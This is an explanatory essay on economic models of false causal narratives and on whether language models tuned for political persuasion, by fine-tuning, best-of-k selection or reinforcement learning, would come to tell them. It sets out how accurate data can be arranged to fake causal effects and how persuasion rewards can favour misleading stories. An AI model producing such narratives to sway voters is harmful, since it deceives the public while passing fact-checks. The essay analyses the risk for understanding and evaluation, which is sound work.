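# AI systems tuned for political persuasion and the spread of false causal narratives

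## What the question is, and the ideas needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to the words that could come next. Anyone who can train such a model, or choose among its drafts, can tune it so that readers change their minds more often, or vote, click or donate more. A *persuasion-tuned model* is one that somebody has trained or filtered to increase some measure of these responses. Politics is an obvious use for such models, and much political argument is about causes, such as whether prices rose because the government overspent, because supply chains broke down, or because the wrong party was in office.

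Economists call such claims *narratives*, and since the mid-2010s some have studied them as small causal models that people fit to the public record. In parts of this theory, a false causal story wins support that the true one cannot, even though the people telling it cite only accurate figures. This raises a question about persuasion-tuned models that ordinary fact-checking does not settle: if training rewards whatever persuades an audience, and false causal stories persuade audiences, will a model produce more of them? And how much of the possible harm does the theory rule out?

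### A popular tax policy and a convenient culprit

Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2025) give an example of a false causal narrative in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*. Coalition C usually doesn't tax wealth, and inequality tends to rise while C governs. A rival coalition, D, also wants to leave wealth untaxed because the tax is unpopular, but the public wants inequality to fall. So D tells the public that inequality falls when C is out of power. D can then copy C's tax policy and still appear to be doing something about inequality by keeping C out of power.

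Invented numbers can illustrate the trick. Suppose C governed for ten years, never taxed wealth, and inequality fell in none of them. Other coalitions governed for another ten years, taxed wealth in eight, and inequality fell in six of those eight. D can truthfully report that inequality fell in six of the ten years without C and in none of the ten years with C. But over the same twenty years, inequality fell in six of the eight years with the tax and in none of the twelve without it, whoever was governing. D proposes keeping C out of office and not taxing wealth, yet inequality fell in neither of the two years when both conditions held.

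This is *confounding*, where two things move together because a third, here the tax, is tied to both. D's claim misleads because D promises the result while keeping the tax at zero. It would do little harm if D meant to tax wealth once in office. A fact-checker would find every figure in D's speech accurate.

A causal model is *misspecified* when it leaves out a true cause or includes a false one, so even people who fit it to accurate data draw wrong conclusions. A *false narrative* is one whose causal model is misspecified. D's false narrative is an *exclusionary narrative* (the economists call it "tribal"), in which good outcomes come from keeping certain groups out of power. In a *denial narrative*, outside forces such as a global supply shock are to blame, and neither policy nor who governs plays any role.

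### How people fit a causal story to a record

To state precisely what D's listeners get wrong, economists use the *causal graph*, which they borrowed from statistics and computer science. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside might change Y. No path of arrows may lead back to its own start. In their review of the field, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) point out that most of a graph's content is in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence while an arrow only allows for one.

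Three simple causal structures are enough for what follows. In a *chain*, X affects Y only through a third variable. In a *fork*, one variable affects two others. Jogging makes people fitter and lighter, so fitness and weight loss go together even if neither causes the other. In a *collider*, two variables both affect a third. Ambuehl and colleagues imagine a university that admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Even if ability and family wealth are unrelated in the population, anyone who looks only at admitted students will find that the richer ones tend to be less able, because donations could make up for lower ability.

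Someone who can only observe, not intervene, cannot tell a chain from a fork, because both imply the same pattern of correlations. A collider implies a different pattern, so someone who has mistaken a collider for a chain could discover the mistake by checking the data.

The arrows settle what affects what. To find out how strongly, the person counts. For each variable she looks up how often it took each value, given the values of its supposed direct causes and ignoring everything else, and then she multiplies these frequencies along the graph. For a chain from an action *a* through an intermediate variable *z* to an outcome *y*, the rule is

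p(y | a) = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *z*. Both terms on the right come straight from the record. Compare the identity that holds for any data whatever, which has p(y | z, a) in place of p(y | z). The believer in the chain has dropped *a* from that term, because she thinks that once she knows *z*, the action has nothing to add. If she is right about that, her answer is exact. If she is wrong, the whole error enters at this one point.

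### Four rows of accurate data

In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) built a dataset for experiments testing whether people reason this way. It shows the error in nearly its simplest form and has four distinct rows, all equally common.

| Action a | Intermediate z | Outcome y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The good outcome is y = 1. It occurs in one of the two rows with a = 0 and one of the two rows with a = 1, so its true chance is 1/2 whatever the action. The intermediate variable is 1 only when both a and y are 1. It is a collider, meaning that both the action and the outcome affect it.

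Suppose somebody tells a chain story: "We only ever see *z* when we take the action, and whenever we see *z*, the outcome is good. So take the action." Both observations are correct. A listener accepts the chain and fits it to the table. When a = 1, *z* is 1 half the time. The outcome is always good when *z* is 1, and it is good in one of the three rows where *z* is 0. Her estimate of the chance of a good outcome for a = 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. When a = 0, *z* is always 0, so her estimate is 1/3. She now believes that the action doubles the chance of success, although it has no effect.

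The damage comes from the figure of 1/3, which averages over rows with different rates of good outcomes. With *z* at 0, the outcome is good half the time if a = 0 and never if a = 1. A simpler check, comparing the average of her two estimates with how often the good outcome occurs, would not have alerted her either, because both are 1/2.

A rival storyteller can use the same accurate table to argue the reverse. He presents *a* and *z* as two separate causes of *y*, with no arrow between them. Charles and Kendall calculate that a listener who fits this graph to the table puts the chance of success at only 1/4 when a = 1. For a = 0, she has to guess at a combination that never occurs in the table, but whatever she guesses, her answer falls between 3/8 and 5/8, so she will always favour not taking the action.

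False beliefs of this sort also cost people money. In the experiment's payment scheme, a subject earns a dollar for a good outcome, chooses how often to take the action, and pays more the further that rate is from one-half. Someone who understands the table stays at one-half and earns 50 cents on average. The theory predicts that someone who believes in the chain will take the action three-quarters of the time, expecting to earn about 54 cents on average but actually earning about 46. The false story therefore looks more profitable to her than the true one, which matters a great deal once stories compete.

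### Where the idea came from

Political scientists had this idea before economists formalized it. In a passage that Eliaz and colleagues quote from *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), Deborah Stone describes one side of a political fight attributing a problem to human purpose, while the other attributes it to nature or to somebody else's intent. According to the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, Stone sorts causal stories into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones. A denial narrative is close to the accidental kind.

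*Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) supplied the mathematics. It took the causal graphs that statisticians had used to describe how the world works and used them to describe what a person believes about it. The person fits the graph to long-run data by the counting rule above. A draft of the paper (Spiegler, 2014) gives the example of a government choosing between austerity and expansion. Growth is high or low by chance, whatever the government does, and public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. But the government believes that debt causes low growth. If past governments chose expansion in half of all years, the data are those of the four-row table with new labels, and the government concludes that expansion doubles the risk of low growth.

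*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) models competition between such stories, with the public adopting whichever combination of narrative and policy promises it the best outcome. An earlier version (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) defends this assumption by arguing that a single citizen has so little influence over policy that believing a hopeful fantasy does her almost no harm. One of its examples is a debate over tariffs. A campaigner claims that trade policy changes imports from China, and that imports change factory employment at home. Each step is backed by a real correlation, but if new technology drives both imports and employment, the case for protection is an illusion. Experimenters still dispute whether people choose stories by what they promise. The 2025 paper with Galperti replaces the single public with social groups that have different tastes, and whatever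 raises the most support wins.

### How developers tune a model on audience response

None of these papers is about language models. If the theory applies to language models, it applies through the training signal, so it helps to know what that signal does at each step.

The simplest method is *fine-tuning* on successful examples, which means adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make similar text more likely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in the UK discuss political issues with chatbots and report their opinions before and after. They then trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the study. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had the model generate its own examples. It wrote competing campaign statements from a candidate's biography, and a second language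 model, playing twenty different voters, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model only on the statement that the majority preferred.

Asking an audience about every draft is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how the audience would respond. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot produced 12 drafts, or 20 in a later study, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This procedure, *best-of-k* selection, does not change the writing model's weights, but it can greatly change what people read. If one draft in twenty told a false causal story and the reward model always scored it highest, the participant would see it 46 per cent of the time with 12 drafts and 64 per cent of the time with 20.

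In *reinforcement learning*, the model repeatedly writes text, a reward model or an audience scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers also combine methods. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes fine-tuning on persuasive text and then training on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. El and Zou note that the usual reinforcement-learning score is a single number for the whole text. If a speech joins four accurate statistics with one false causal link and scores well, the algorithm makes all five more likely, because the score does not identify which of them were persuasive.

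Training hard on a score can also move a model far from its earlier behaviour, so developers often add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm then maximises the score minus the model's divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a weight the developer sets. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original odds between two texts by the exponential of the difference in their scores divided by that weight. Suppose a model starts out giving the true account 90 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time, and the false one scores higher by twice the weight. After training, the model gives the false account about 45 per cent of the time. If the weight is four times as large and the scores are the same, it does so about 15 per cent of the time.

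The penalty does not depend on whether a text is true. It keeps a model close to its behaviour before tuning, so if the model already produced a fluent false narrative, the penalty will do little to remove it. It also limits the gain the developer wanted from tuning. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which this kind of penalty reduced harmful behaviour but made the model perform worse. That loss of performance gives anyone competing for votes a reason to set the penalty low.

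### Two meanings of "converge"

The worry that tuned models will "converge" on false narratives runs together two processes that work on different timescales.

A training run converges when further training hardly changes how the model writes. The audience stays the same throughout the run, as El and Zou's twenty characters did. The public record also stays the same, because no government enacts anything between training steps. If a false narrative scores best with that audience, the model can end up telling it every time.

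A political system converges, in the economists' sense, when it reaches a stable long-run mix of *political platforms*, each a bundle of a policy, a coalition of groups and a narrative. The record changes along the way because the winners carry out their policies and everybody sees the results. Ambuehl and colleagues explain the 2020 model with face masks in an epidemic. When nearly everyone wears a mask, cases are low, and the claim that masks do nothing becomes attractive because it implies that people could stop wearing them and cases would stay low. People take their masks off, cases climb, and the claim that masks work becomes the more hopeful one. Neither claim keeps the whole public's support for long. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to interpret such a mix as a series of swings, in which different narratives dominate at different times and the equilibrium describes the average.

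So a model might settle within days on a story that no political system could rely on indefinitely. Coalition D's figure of six years in ten came entirely from years when somebody taxed wealth. If D governs for five years without the tax, the figure falls to six in fifteen, and D's story starts to become less persuasive. A reward model trained before D took office would keep scoring that story as highly as before until somebody retrained it.

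## The benchmark model in which the most mobilising story wins

How far coalition D's story would fall, and what would replace it, depends on the other policies and stories on offer. Eliaz and colleagues use the wealth-tax example to introduce a model of this competition that can be solved in full by hand. In the model, false stories win a predictable share of the time, which depends on how much people like each policy for its own sake, and the true story wins the rest.

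### The parts of the model

The model has one public outcome, such as low inflation or national security, which is either good or bad, and everybody agrees on which is which. A government can choose policy g or policy b. Under g the outcome is good with probability q, and under b it is never good. Nothing else, including who governs, affects the outcome.

Society consists of groups with their own political representatives, like the Flemish and French parties in Belgium. Each group has a *mobilisation propensity* for each policy, written f(group, policy), which measures how readily its members will vote, march or sign petitions for that policy, leaving aside what they expect it to achieve. It reflects the group's size, its moral view of the policy, the burden the policy places on its members and how hard they find it to take part in politics. A group with zero propensity for a policy opposes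 it on principle and never joins a coalition that proposes it.

A narrative is a list of supposed causes. The true narrative lists only the policy. An exclusionary narrative leaves out the policy and lists whether certain groups are in power. The denial narrative is an empty list. People who accept a narrative look at past periods when the listed causes were the same as they would be under the proposed government, and check how often those periods turned out well. Someone who accepts that "security is good when the Left is out of power" looks only at the years without the Left in power. Someone who accepts the denial narrative has no causes to sort the years by, so she uses the average over all of them.

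The mobilisation of a political platform is

M = p(good | listed causes) × F(coalition, policy)

where F is the sum of the propensities of the groups in the coalition. The platform with the highest M takes power and carries out its policy, and the result goes into the record. An *equilibrium* is a long-run mix of platforms in which every one that ever takes power raises as much support as any possible platform could, given the record that this same mix produces. One technical condition matters later. Every combination of policy and coalition has to occur now and then by accident, however rarely, so that the record has something to report about it.

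If the true narrative were the only one available, a platform with policy b would offer zero probability of a good outcome and mobilise nobody. Policy g would always win, so Eliaz and colleagues call it the "rational" policy.

### Two groups and a tax

The simplest case has two groups that never govern together, and the issue is taxation. High taxes (g) usually pay for a public service that works, and low taxes (b) never do. Group 1 is easier than group 2 to mobilise for high taxes and harder to mobilise for low taxes. With only two groups, "things go well when we are in power" and "things go well when they are out of power" are the same claim, so only three distinct stories remain.

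This society has exactly one equilibrium, in which at most three platforms ever take power (Proposition 1 of the paper). Group 1 can win with high taxes and the true narrative or with low taxes and the exclusionary narrative, and group 2 can win with low taxes and the denial narrative. The platform with the true narrative is in power for a fraction f(1,g)/f(2,b) of the time, or all of the time if that ratio is above one. The exclusionary narrative appears only if the denial narrative does.

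Suppose that q = 0.8, f(1,g) = 3, f(2,g) = 1, f(1,b) = 4 and f(2,b) = 5. Both groups prefer low taxes, other things equal. The true narrative then wins 3/5 of the time. The proof gives the other shares as (5 − 4)/5 = 1/5 for denial and (4 − 3)/5 = 1/5 for the exclusionary narrative.

| Government | Narrative | Share of time | Believed chance of good outcome | True chance | Propensity | Mobilisation |
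|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high taxes | True | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Group 2, low taxes | Denial | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Group 1, low taxes | Exclusionary | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |

The beliefs in the fourth column come directly from the record. Taxes are high 60 per cent of the time and the service then works 80 per cent of the time, so it works 48 per cent of the time overall, which is what group 2's supporters expect. Group 1 governs 80 per cent of the time and sets high taxes in three-quarters of that, so the service works in 60 per cent of its periods in office, and its supporters expect the same in future. Both figures summarise the past correctly but are far too high as forecasts for the next low-tax government, under which the service will not work. No other combination would do better. The best alternative, group 1 offering low taxes with the denial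 narrative, raises 1.92.

False narratives cut the rate of good outcomes from 80 per cent to 48. Making the good policy work better would not change how often governments choose it, because q does not appear in the formula for the shares. If high taxes always paid for a working service, the true narrative would become more attractive, but the record behind the other two would improve in the same proportion, so taxes would still be high only 60 per cent of the time.

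The exclusionary narrative does no extra damage to policy here, because without it denial would win 40 per cent of the time instead of 20. It does change who holds office. Group 1 has earned a reputation by raising taxes, and the exclusionary narrative lets it use that reputation to govern for a while with low taxes, so it holds office 80 per cent of the time instead of 60.

All of this requires f(2,b) to be larger than f(1,g). If group 1's propensity for high taxes were 5 or more, the true narrative would win permanently. False narratives can succeed where it is harder to mobilise people for the policy that works than for the one that doesn't, and a persuasion-tuned model would gain the most from using them on those issues.

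### Why no story keeps the lead

The true narrative never disappears because both false narratives depend on past periods of high taxes. If every government set low taxes, the service would never work, and believers in either false narrative would see from the record that their chance of success was close to zero. Their mobilisation would also fall towards zero, while group 1 could still raise 2.4 by proposing high taxes and telling the truth.

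The argument depends on the record showing that high taxes work, and the condition about accidents guarantees that. Eliaz and colleagues note in their proof that without this condition, a society could stay with b forever, because everyone believes that g would turn out just as badly and nobody ever tries it. *Election Campaign with Statements* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2026), a later model, shows how that can happen. Voters recall past cases one at a time until one confirms or refutes a party's claim. If the ruling party always follows its favourite policy, voters have no cases of the alternative to recall. A party whose policy succeeds more than half the time can then stay in office by praising it, even if the other policy would succeed more often.

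In the tax model, the three platforms take power in a cycle. Suppose group 1 has governed for 60 periods with high taxes and the true narrative, and the service has worked at its average rate of 80 per cent. Group 2 now proposes low taxes and claims that policy does not affect whether the service works. People who believe this put the chance of the service working at 0.8, so group 2 raises 0.8 × 5 = 4, against 2.4 for group 1. Group 2 takes over, the service stops working, and the share of periods in which it has worked starts to fall.

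After 15 periods of this, the average is down to 0.64 and denial raises 3.2. Group 1 has never governed with low taxes, so its own record is undamaged. It can now match group 2 by offering low taxes and pointing to how well things went when it was in charge, which also raises 3.2 (0.8 × 4). Each period it then governs with low taxes lowers both its own record and the overall average. Over the next 25 periods the exclusionary narrative wins about 20 times and denial about 5, and support for both keeps shrinking. By period 100 all three platforms raise 2.4, and the true narrative is competitive again. From then on they alternate in a ratio of three to one to one, with ever smaller swings, because each new period is a smaller part of a longer record. Eliaz and colleagues prove that a process of this kind settles on the equilibrium shares.

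Governments in this cycle change their policies even though nobody's tastes have changed. How persuasive each story appears also depends on when it is tested. A test of audience response would show denial to be far more persuasive than the truth in period 61, but no more or less persuasive in period 100.

The swings shrink because people give every past period equal weight. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, Eliaz and colleagues suggest a more realistic reading, in which people who hear a story recall the last time its condition held and judge by that one anecdote. They leave open whether politics would then settle into the same long-run mix.

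### Why the stories shut groups out

With more than two groups, blaming outsiders and praising insiders are no longer the same claim, and only blame survives in the model. The paper's main example is about national security, and here the hawkish policy works. According to a footnote, this offsets the left-wing slant of the tax example. The Right opposes the dovish policy on principle, and the two factions of the Left oppose the hawkish one. The Centre will accept either but prefers the dovish policy because it requires fewer sacrifices.

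The paper solves this case in symbols, so this example uses invented numbers to make it easier to follow. The hawkish policy works 80 per cent of the time. The propensities for it are 2 for the Right and 1 for the Centre. The propensities for the dovish policy are 4 for the Centre and 1 for each faction of the Left. These numbers give the following equilibrium.

| Coalition and policy | Narrative | Share of time | Believed chance | Propensity |
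|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and Centre, hawkish | True | 1/2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Centre alone, dovish | Security is good when the whole Left is out | 1/6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Centre and Left faction A, dovish | Security is good when faction B is out | 1/6 | 0.48 | 5 |
| Centre and Left faction B, dovish | Security is good when faction A is out | 1/6 | 0.48 | 5 |

Every platform again raises 2.4, because larger crowds are offset by lower confidence. When the Centre governs alone, it carries out the policy that the Left wants and credits the Left's absence for the country's safety. The Centre loses 2 units of propensity by shutting out both factions, but it gains a better statistic to support its story, because the years without any Left party in government include all the hawkish years and only a few dovish ones. If it shut out one faction, it would lose less propensity but convince people less. If it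 shut out nobody and told the denial story, it would have 6 units of propensity and a believed chance of only 0.4, which also gives 2.4.

The Centre gains nothing by praising itself, because it is in every government. Security is good in 40 per cent of the years when the Centre holds office, which is also the average over all years, so "things go well when the Centre governs" adds nothing to the denial story. With that praise story, the Centre governing alone would raise only 1.6. Praising its partners on the Left would not help either, since they have governed only with the dovish policy and have no successes. The Right has a good record, but it won't join a dovish coalition.

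This holds in general. To be worth praising, a group must have been in office when the good policy was in force and be willing to support the bad one. Every coalition would want such a group, so it would always be in power, and its presence would no longer distinguish good years from bad. A group can remain useful as a scapegoat if governments exclude it sometimes but not too often. Even the Left as a whole can serve as a scapegoat, although its two factions never govern together. These stories do more harm as a society splits into more factions, but how much more depends on which groups people have names for.

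Evidence from American politics fits part of this model. Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025), in *Blameocracy*, trained a language model to sort 4.2 million tweets by members of Congress according to whether they blamed a political actor for a bad outcome, claimed credit for a good one, or did neither. When the share of blame in a politician's tweets rose by one standard deviation, small donations rose by about 2.6 per cent in a county with average Twitter use, compared with about 0.5 per cent for credit. In surveys before the 2020 House elections, support for a representative rose by one percentage point in the week after days when they tweeted only blame, and the effect faded within two weeks. Negative tweets that made no causal claim brought no such gain. Bilotta and colleagues also judged, with the help of an AI system, that only about a tenth of the economic claims were sound as stated,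 and that blame, which brought the larger rise in donations, needed qualifying more often than credit did.

However, the model does not explain the result. It treats blame and praise as equivalent when there are two parties, as in Congress. Many of the blaming tweets also name a policy, which exclusionary narratives never do. Politicians claimed credit more often than they assigned blame, in 20 per cent of tweets compared with 16 per cent. Moderate donors gave more in response to credit and less in response to blame, while donors at the ideological extremes did the reverse.

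The gap may arise because voters judge a slogan by the first relevant case they recall, as they do in Eliaz and Rubinstein's model. "Our policy leads to success" and "all failures come from their policy" are logically equivalent, so the same cases refute both. But successes of our policy confirm the first slogan, while failures of theirs confirm the second. Which slogan wins more votes therefore depends on which kind of case people have seen more often, and after a few bad years that may well be the other side's failures.

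### How much rests on the assumptions

Eliaz and colleagues say they assume that b never works to keep the algebra simple. They believe their results would hold if b sometimes worked, provided that people's liking for g is not too low compared with their liking for b. The tax example supports this. If low taxes also led to a working service one time in five, high taxes would be in force about 47 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the service would still work 48 per cent of the time. A bad policy that sometimes works is easier to defend with a false narrative. But if low taxes worked more than 48 per cent of the time, group 2 could win while telling the truth, and voters would be choosing low taxes with an accurate understanding of their effects.

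Assuming that only policy matters is a much bigger step. In reality some governments are more competent than others, so "things go well when they are out" may be partly true. Political scientists have long argued that voters who judge parties by results keep governments accountable and help select able ones. Eliaz and colleagues argue that judging by results can instead keep bad policies going, but in their model ability makes no difference. Their result shows that this kind of voting can do harm, but not how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

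Partisan blame does not prove that anyone believes a false narrative. *Ambiguous Attribution* (Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, 2026) studies places where regional and central governments share responsibility. People in these places cannot tell which government caused a result, so those who credit the party they like and blame the one they dislike may be reasoning correctly from what they already believed. The pattern disappears where one party runs both governments.

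Eliaz and colleagues also chose to multiply belief by propensity mainly for convenience, but they show two ways in which the product could arise. In the first, each person weighs a public service worth 1 to her against her tax bill. If she approves of the platform's policy and puts its chance of success at p, she supports it when her income is below p divided by the tax rate. If incomes are spread evenly, doubling p doubles the number of people below that threshold, so support is proportional to belief. In the second, low taxes bring benefits at once and high taxes only later, and people differ in how much effort it takes them to participate in politics. This effort must also be spread evenly. In the 2022 version, they add that this "by no means rationalizes the individuals' behavior", because nobody in the model considers whether taking part will change anything.

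Because the model multiplies, a candidate who promises low taxes and admits that the public service will fail mobilises nobody, not even people who hate taxes. Low taxes therefore always need a false narrative in this model. If some of group 2 would turn out for low taxes regardless of the results, their party would need one less. The model also leaves out people who protest against one policy without supporting another, and some of the response to blame on Twitter may be this kind of protest.

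Ambuehl and colleagues group this model with others in which people turn out in greater numbers the more strongly they believe that their side will deliver. It assumes less about voters than Eliaz and Spiegler's 2020 model, in which each person adopts whichever story promises most. Direct experimental tests found little support for that assumption. In the two-group case, the benchmark model requires only that each party's supporters vote when its message gives them hope and stay at home when it doesn't. The model still relies on competition between political platforms to match each group with its most rousing story.

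Anyone can freely propose any mix of policy, coalition and narrative in this competition, and whichever raises the most support wins. Eliaz and colleagues borrow the idea from economic models of competitive markets, where a firm with a better offer can always enter. They defend it as a way to study competition for public opinion without modelling how parliaments form coalitions. In the 2022 version, they say they do not model an explicit game between platforms because they are interested in public opinion broadly rather than in particular electoral rules.

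So nobody in the model plans ahead. Group 1 uses up its reputation as soon as doing so helps it, although a party that expected to fight more elections might save some of it by keeping taxes high for longer. Nor does group 2 respond by pointing out that things went well under group 1 only because taxes were high. That reply is the true narrative, which is available to everyone all along but gives nobody a reason to rally for low taxes. Eliaz and colleagues add that politicians can hide the contradiction by promising the popular policy in one speech and telling the story in another.

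The cycles, at least, do not depend on the mobilisation formula. Eliaz and Rubinstein's model, which also has no strategic game, replaces mobilisation with voters who recall cases, and power still changes hands. If the two parties behave identically in office and their favourite policies succeed 70 and 60 per cent of the time, the challenger can always find a claim that beats the incumbent's. The party that favours the better policy therefore keeps losing office to a rival whose policy is slightly worse.

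## The limits that theory puts on false stories

The good policy was in force 60 per cent of the time in the tax example and half the time in the security example, even though anyone could tell a false story. Those shares came from invented numbers. Someone judging a persuasion-tuned model would want to know whether good policy must always survive to some degree, and how badly a single false story can mislead the people who accept it. Economists have worked out limits on both, under conditions that may or may not hold when a language model writes the stories.

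### How often good policy survives

Eliaz and colleagues prove a general result (Theorem 1) for any number of groups and any list of permitted stories, provided the list includes the true narrative and the denial narrative. Let F(N,g) be the whole society's mobilisation propensity for the good policy, summed over all groups, and F(N,b) the same sum for the bad policy. If F(N,b) is at least as large as F(N,g), the good policy is in force for a share of the time that is above zero and at most

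F(N,g) / F(N,b)

If people like the good policy better to begin with, it is always in force.

The denial narrative sets the ceiling on how often policy g can be in force. Anyone can use it to propose policy b to every group that will accept it, and believers then expect a good outcome with probability q times the share of time that g has been in force. If that share were above F(N,g)/F(N,b), the denial platform would attract more support than the true narrative and come to power, and the share would fall again. In the security example, the sums F(N,g) and F(N,b) are 3 and 6, so the hawkish policy can be in force at most half the time.

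This is an upper limit on the share of years with good policy, so it sets a minimum for the harm but no maximum. The theorem's only lower limit is that the share is above zero, which one year of good policy in a thousand would satisfy. How far a society falls below the upper limit depends on which groups people have names for.

Proposition 3 gives the exact share for one way of naming them. Every group has a yes or no value on several attributes, such as living in a city or having a degree. Some attributes mark off the groups that oppose the good policy, which in the security example are the Left, and another m attributes divide the Left internally. A storyteller may blame any set of groups that share certain values, such as "the urban Left" or "graduates on the Left". The formula also requires that the groups willing to support g have, taken together, a higher propensity for b. The share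 is then

F(N,g) / ( F(N^g,b) + max{m,1} · F(N\N^g,b) )

where N^g is the set of groups that do not oppose g, N\N^g is the set of groups that do, and max{m,1} is the larger of m and 1.

The security example had F(N,g) = 3, a propensity of 4 for the dovish policy in the Centre and 2 on the Left, and one attribute dividing the Left, so the share was 3/(4 + 2) = 0.5. With two attributes the share is 3/8 = 0.375, and with three it is 3/10 = 0.3. The total liking for each policy and the ceiling of 0.5 are the same in all three cases. With ten attributes the share would be 0.125.

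To see why, suppose two attributes, urban or rural and graduate or non-graduate, split the Left into four equal factions. The Centre can then govern with half of the Left in four ways, blaming the other half each time. When it governs with the rural Left, its failures spoil the record of years without the urban Left, but not the record of years without Left graduates, because rural graduates are in the government. Each new attribute therefore gives the Centre two more such records, which look good until failures in government spoil them. In equilibrium, each of the four half-Left stories wins an eighth of the time, the story that blames the whole Left wins another eighth, and the true narrative wins the remaining three-eighths.

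Polarisation makes this worse. If 0.5 of the propensity for the dovish policy moved from the Centre to the Left, the society as a whole would like the policy no more than before, but with two attributes the share would fall from 0.375 to about 0.35. With one attribute, the share would stay at 0.5.

Labels can also nest, as "the Left", "the religious Left" and "the Orthodox Left" do. Proposition 4 uses the same formula for nested labels, but m becomes the number of levels below "the Left". Two levels again give 0.375 and three give 0.3.

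### Why more stories can do less harm

If storytellers can blame any set of existing groups, including awkward ones such as "everyone on the Left except rural graduates", the share of good policy returns to its ceiling, which is 0.5 here (Proposition 5). This happens even though every earlier story is still available, along with many new ones.

With four equal factions, the only false stories that win are those that blame the whole Left or all but one of its factions. A Centre that governs with one faction has a propensity of 4.5 behind it, compared with 5 when it governed with two. It makes up for this because its supporters put the chance of security at 0.53, up from 0.48.

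Under these narrow coalitions, the record stops supporting the false stories sooner, because each failure counts against several of them. When the Centre governs with only the rural graduates, its failures count against the story it is telling, and also against "security is good when the urban Left is out" and "security is good when Left non-graduates are out", because both groups are out of office too. When the Centre governed with two factions at a time, each failure counted against only one of the four half-Left stories.

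By Theorem 2, exclusionary narratives do no extra damage to policy exactly when two conditions hold. Both concern labels that cover only part of the Left. First, any two of the broadest such labels, meaning those that do not sit inside a broader partial label, must together cover the whole Left. Second, every narrower label must be exactly the overlap of the broader labels that contain it. The share then equals the ceiling however strongly the Left supports b. "The urban Left" and "Left graduates" fail the first condition because together they miss rural people without degrees. "All but the rural graduates" and "all but the urban graduates" satisfy it. Nested labels satisfy the first condition but fail the second once they go more than one level deep.

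This is partly reassuring about a language model that can write any story, since the number of stories it can produce does not by itself determine the harm. But the audience has to recognise a label and know when the people it covers were in office, which Eliaz and colleagues give as a reason for restricting the list of stories. In Israel some parties represent particular ethnic and religious groups, so the public can see when each group held power. In the United States the link between parties and groups is less clear.

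The more realistic danger is that a model popularises one more simple division, because a complicated scapegoat such as "everyone on the Left except rural graduates" would make a poor slogan. In a society with two simple divisions, adding a third would cut the share of good policy from 0.375 to 0.3, whereas making every combination of groups a believable scapegoat would raise it to 0.5.

All these figures hold people's liking for the policies fixed. If persuasive messages raised the total propensity for the dovish policy from 6 to 8, the ceiling would fall to 0.375 without any new story. The results also cover only stories whose causes are policies and groups in power. They don't cover the chain story about the four-row table, which put an intermediate variable between the action and the outcome.

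### How large a false effect can look

Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019), in *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, asked how strong a relationship a story of this kind can fake. They measure strength by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two variables have no linear relationship. In their model, an analyst wants to convince an audience that one variable strongly affects another. He has unlimited accurate data and cannot tamper with them, but he chooses which other variables to include and how to connect them. He then estimates each connection by ordinary regression and combines the estimates.

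The audience can check only whether the model gets the average and spread of each variable right. The reasoning is that ordinary people would notice if a model showed inflation swinging wildly when real inflation is steady, but would find it much harder to check how variables move together.

If the true correlation is r and the model has n variables, including the two of interest, the largest correlation that can pass this check is

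(cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1)))^(n − 1)

This holds for almost every possible pattern of true correlations. The worst case is a chain in which each variable affects only the next.

The formula can be explained with geometry. If we draw each variable as an arrow of length 1, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so unrelated variables are at right angles. An analyst with one intermediate variable does best to place it halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. Its correlation with each is then about 0.71, and the chain model multiplies the two correlations to get 0.5. With ten variables, there are nine steps of 10 degrees. Each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.985, and multiplying nine of these gives 0.87.

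| Variables in the model | Largest apparent correlation if the truth is 0 | Largest if the truth is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A fact-checker who tested the ten-variable story link by link would confirm that all nine links are real and very strong correlations. The error is the assumption that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. In the four-row table, a milder case, the intermediate variable has a correlation of about 0.58 with both the action and the outcome, and the chain story turns these into a false correlation of 1/3 between the action and the outcome.

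Real data can come close to the limit. In World Health Organization figures for 2009, the correlation across countries between urban population and men's deaths from liver cancer is 0.05. With coal consumption as the intermediate variable, the chain model gives a correlation of 0.43, against a theoretical maximum of 0.525. The model also offers a plausible mechanism, in which cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss found that an analyst could produce a modest false correlation by choosing from only ten candidate variables, and could approach the limit by choosing from hundreds. A program that searches large datasets for persuasive links would have the larger set to choose from.

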